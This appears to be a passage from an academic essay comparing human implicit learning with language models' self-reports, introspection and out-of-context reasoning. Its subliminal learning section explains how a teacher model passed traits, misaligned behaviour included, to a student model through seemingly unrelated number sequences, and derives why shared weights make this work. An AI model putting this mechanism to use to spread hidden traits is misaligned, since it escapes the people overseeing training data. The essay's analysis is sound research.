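A model that learns 3x + 2 from examples and then writes down the formula doesn't fit the usual profile of implicit learning, in which people can apply a pattern but not state it, as Reber's participants did. The formula also makes the information criterion easier to meet, because the experimenter can check whether it predicts the model's answers. Some functions did produce a gap between use and definition, as when a model calculated 1.75x well but defined it as 2x. But the definition may have been imprecise because the model had learned the function only imprecisely. Showing that the model had learned more than it could state would require comparing its calculations and definitions on a common scale, as Meyen and colleagues did with search times and recognition.

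The early Pangolin experiments resemble the other half of Berry and Broadbent's result, in which people who received an explanation of the system could answer questions about it but were no better at controlling it. GPT-3 was likewise better at reciting that Pangolin answers in German than at answering in German itself.

Agarwal's recipe model, which avoided five ingredients but could hardly name any of them, looks much more like a case of implicit learning. But the test of what it knew may not meet Shanks and St. John's criteria. The model may have learned to replace butter with olive oil, or not to write the word "butter". If so, a question about banned ingredients tests for knowledge it never acquired. Listing the ingredients also meant writing the words that training had suppressed, whereas Reber's participants had no trouble naming the letters in their strings. A better test would put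 the words in the question and ask the model to pick the ones it avoids.

Other self-reports by models also depended on the test, since open questions brought out less than a choice between two descriptions. People likewise show more knowledge when they choose the next letter than when they describe what they learned. In both cases, the right choice could come from something other than reportable knowledge. With models, though, an experimenter can measure the probability of the correct answer even when the model doesn't give it. Unlike a person, a model can also be copied, so an experimenter can question one copy while an identical copy does the task, without the questions affecting the behavior.

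A language model that can state a fact but not its source resembles a person with source amnesia. By Shanks and St. John's standards, being unable to name the source isn't evidence of unconscious learning in either case. The comparison is also loose, because amnesia is a loss of memory, whereas language models generally keep no record of training as a series of episodes. They can learn about sources that the text names, as GPT-3 did with TechNews and BusinessNews, but unattributed text gives them no such information to lose.

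Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about AI agents in general matched the models' own behavior at least as well as their predictions about themselves did. By Nisbett and Wilson's reasoning about observers, we need not suppose that the models have any special knowledge of themselves. But Newell and Shanks note that in later experiments people predicted themselves better than observers could. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in models too, though later studies disagree. So neither literature supports the claim that self-reports never contain information an observer lacks.

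The comparison also extends to how people and models weigh evidence. A doctor may know which symptoms matter without knowing how heavily each one counts in a diagnosis. Plunkett and colleagues' models could report the weights behind their choices, though only roughly. Several commentators on Newell and Shanks warn that a low score on a test of such reports can mislead. If a doctor diagnoses a patient by comparing them with earlier patients, a formula that adds up symptoms describes the judgment badly, and the doctor's honest report will seem wrong. The same could happen with a model whose choices don't follow the formula researchers fitted to them.

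### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing everything except numbers, they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Misaligned behavior also passed from a teacher to a student through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

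The effect depends on the two models having the same starting weights. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change εΔ, and let D be the matrix that describes how the output on some text responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output on that text then differs from the student's by about εDΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

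s = ηε DᵀDΔ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · s = ηε |DΔ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's direction, and it moves them toward that direction whenever the teacher's change affects its output on the text, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single small step. It applies only loosely to the owl experiment, because that teacher got its preference from a prompt and the student took many steps. But it fits their finding that traits mostly failed to pass between models built on different base models.

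Subliminal learning works differently from subliminal perception, despite the name. A subliminal word is shown too briefly or too faintly to see easily, but anyone who sees it for longer can read it, and its meaning is supposed to produce the effect. The student model processes every number in full, and the numbers don't mean "owl" even to a careful reader. When Cloud and colleagues put them in a model's prompt, the preference for owls didn't appear. The numbers affect the student only through training, and only if its weights are similar to the teacher's.

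The evidence for subliminal learning in people is also weaker. Shanks and St. John report that controlled tests of subliminal messages and self-help tapes found no effect. In one study, patients who had heard words such as "yellow" and "green" under anesthesia were later more likely to name them when asked for colors. But many similar studies found no such effect, and some patients may not have been fully unconscious.

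In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the student model could state the preference it had acquired, and the researchers measured the preference by asking for it. The student presumably couldn't state where the preference came from, and in that respect it is closer to source amnesia than to unconscious knowledge. The comparison with source amnesia is also limited, because the source never contained the preference in a form that anyone could remember.

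### The missing conscious condition

Experiments on people define unconscious influence by contrasting it with conscious influence. An experimenter can show a word for a few hundredths of a second, then show it for long enough that the participant says they saw it, and compare the effects. The participant's report counts as a sign of awareness because people can usually say what they are conscious of. Researchers don't agree on what would make a model conscious of something, so calling a model's use of a stored fact "unconscious" assumes a contrast that may not exist. The human evidence isn't a firm reference point either, if critics such as Newell and Shanks are right that good examples of unconscious influence are rare.

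One reply is to define the contrast by function. Information would be available to a model if the model could report it and use it flexibly in new tasks. It would influence the model without being available if it affected only a narrow behavior. This approach is easier to defend because Shanks and Newell themselves say that researchers should define awareness as reportable knowledge when measuring it. Under that definition, researchers can compare people with models without deciding whether models have experiences.

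But researchers trust people's reports partly for reasons that don't carry over to models. People generally learn to report what they see and feel while seeing and feeling it. Models learn to talk about mental states from text people wrote, which is enough for them to be able to produce a convincing report. The functional definition therefore needs its requirement of flexible use, and an experimenter should also check that the report depends on the state it describes. Even then, the results concern access to information in Block's sense and leave open whether the model has experiences.

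Several distinctions in language models might correspond to the one between conscious and unconscious influence in people. One is whether a fact is in the prompt or the weights. This affects how easily a model can combine the fact with others, but models can often report facts from either source. Another is whether the model writes out its reasoning. Doing so makes the steps visible to others, but the model may also be able to report steps it doesn't write down. The J-space comes closest, but it is defined in terms of what the model is disposed to say, so the model's reports aren't independent evidence that the J-space resembles conscious access. The J-space's effects on reasoning are more informative.

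Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with a Spanish passage is close to a functional version of the design used with people. Swapping the language in the model's J-space changed its answers about the passage but not the language in which it continued the text, so only some of its behavior depended on the reportable state. Researchers on implicit learning have looked for this kind of dissociation in people, but they relied on failed tests of awareness, whereas this experiment intervened on the state itself. The information came from the prompt rather than the weights, though. An equivalent test of out-of-context reasoning would alter the reportable form of a fact implanted by fine-tuning, such as the language Pangolin uses, and check which of the model's behaviors still follow the original fact.
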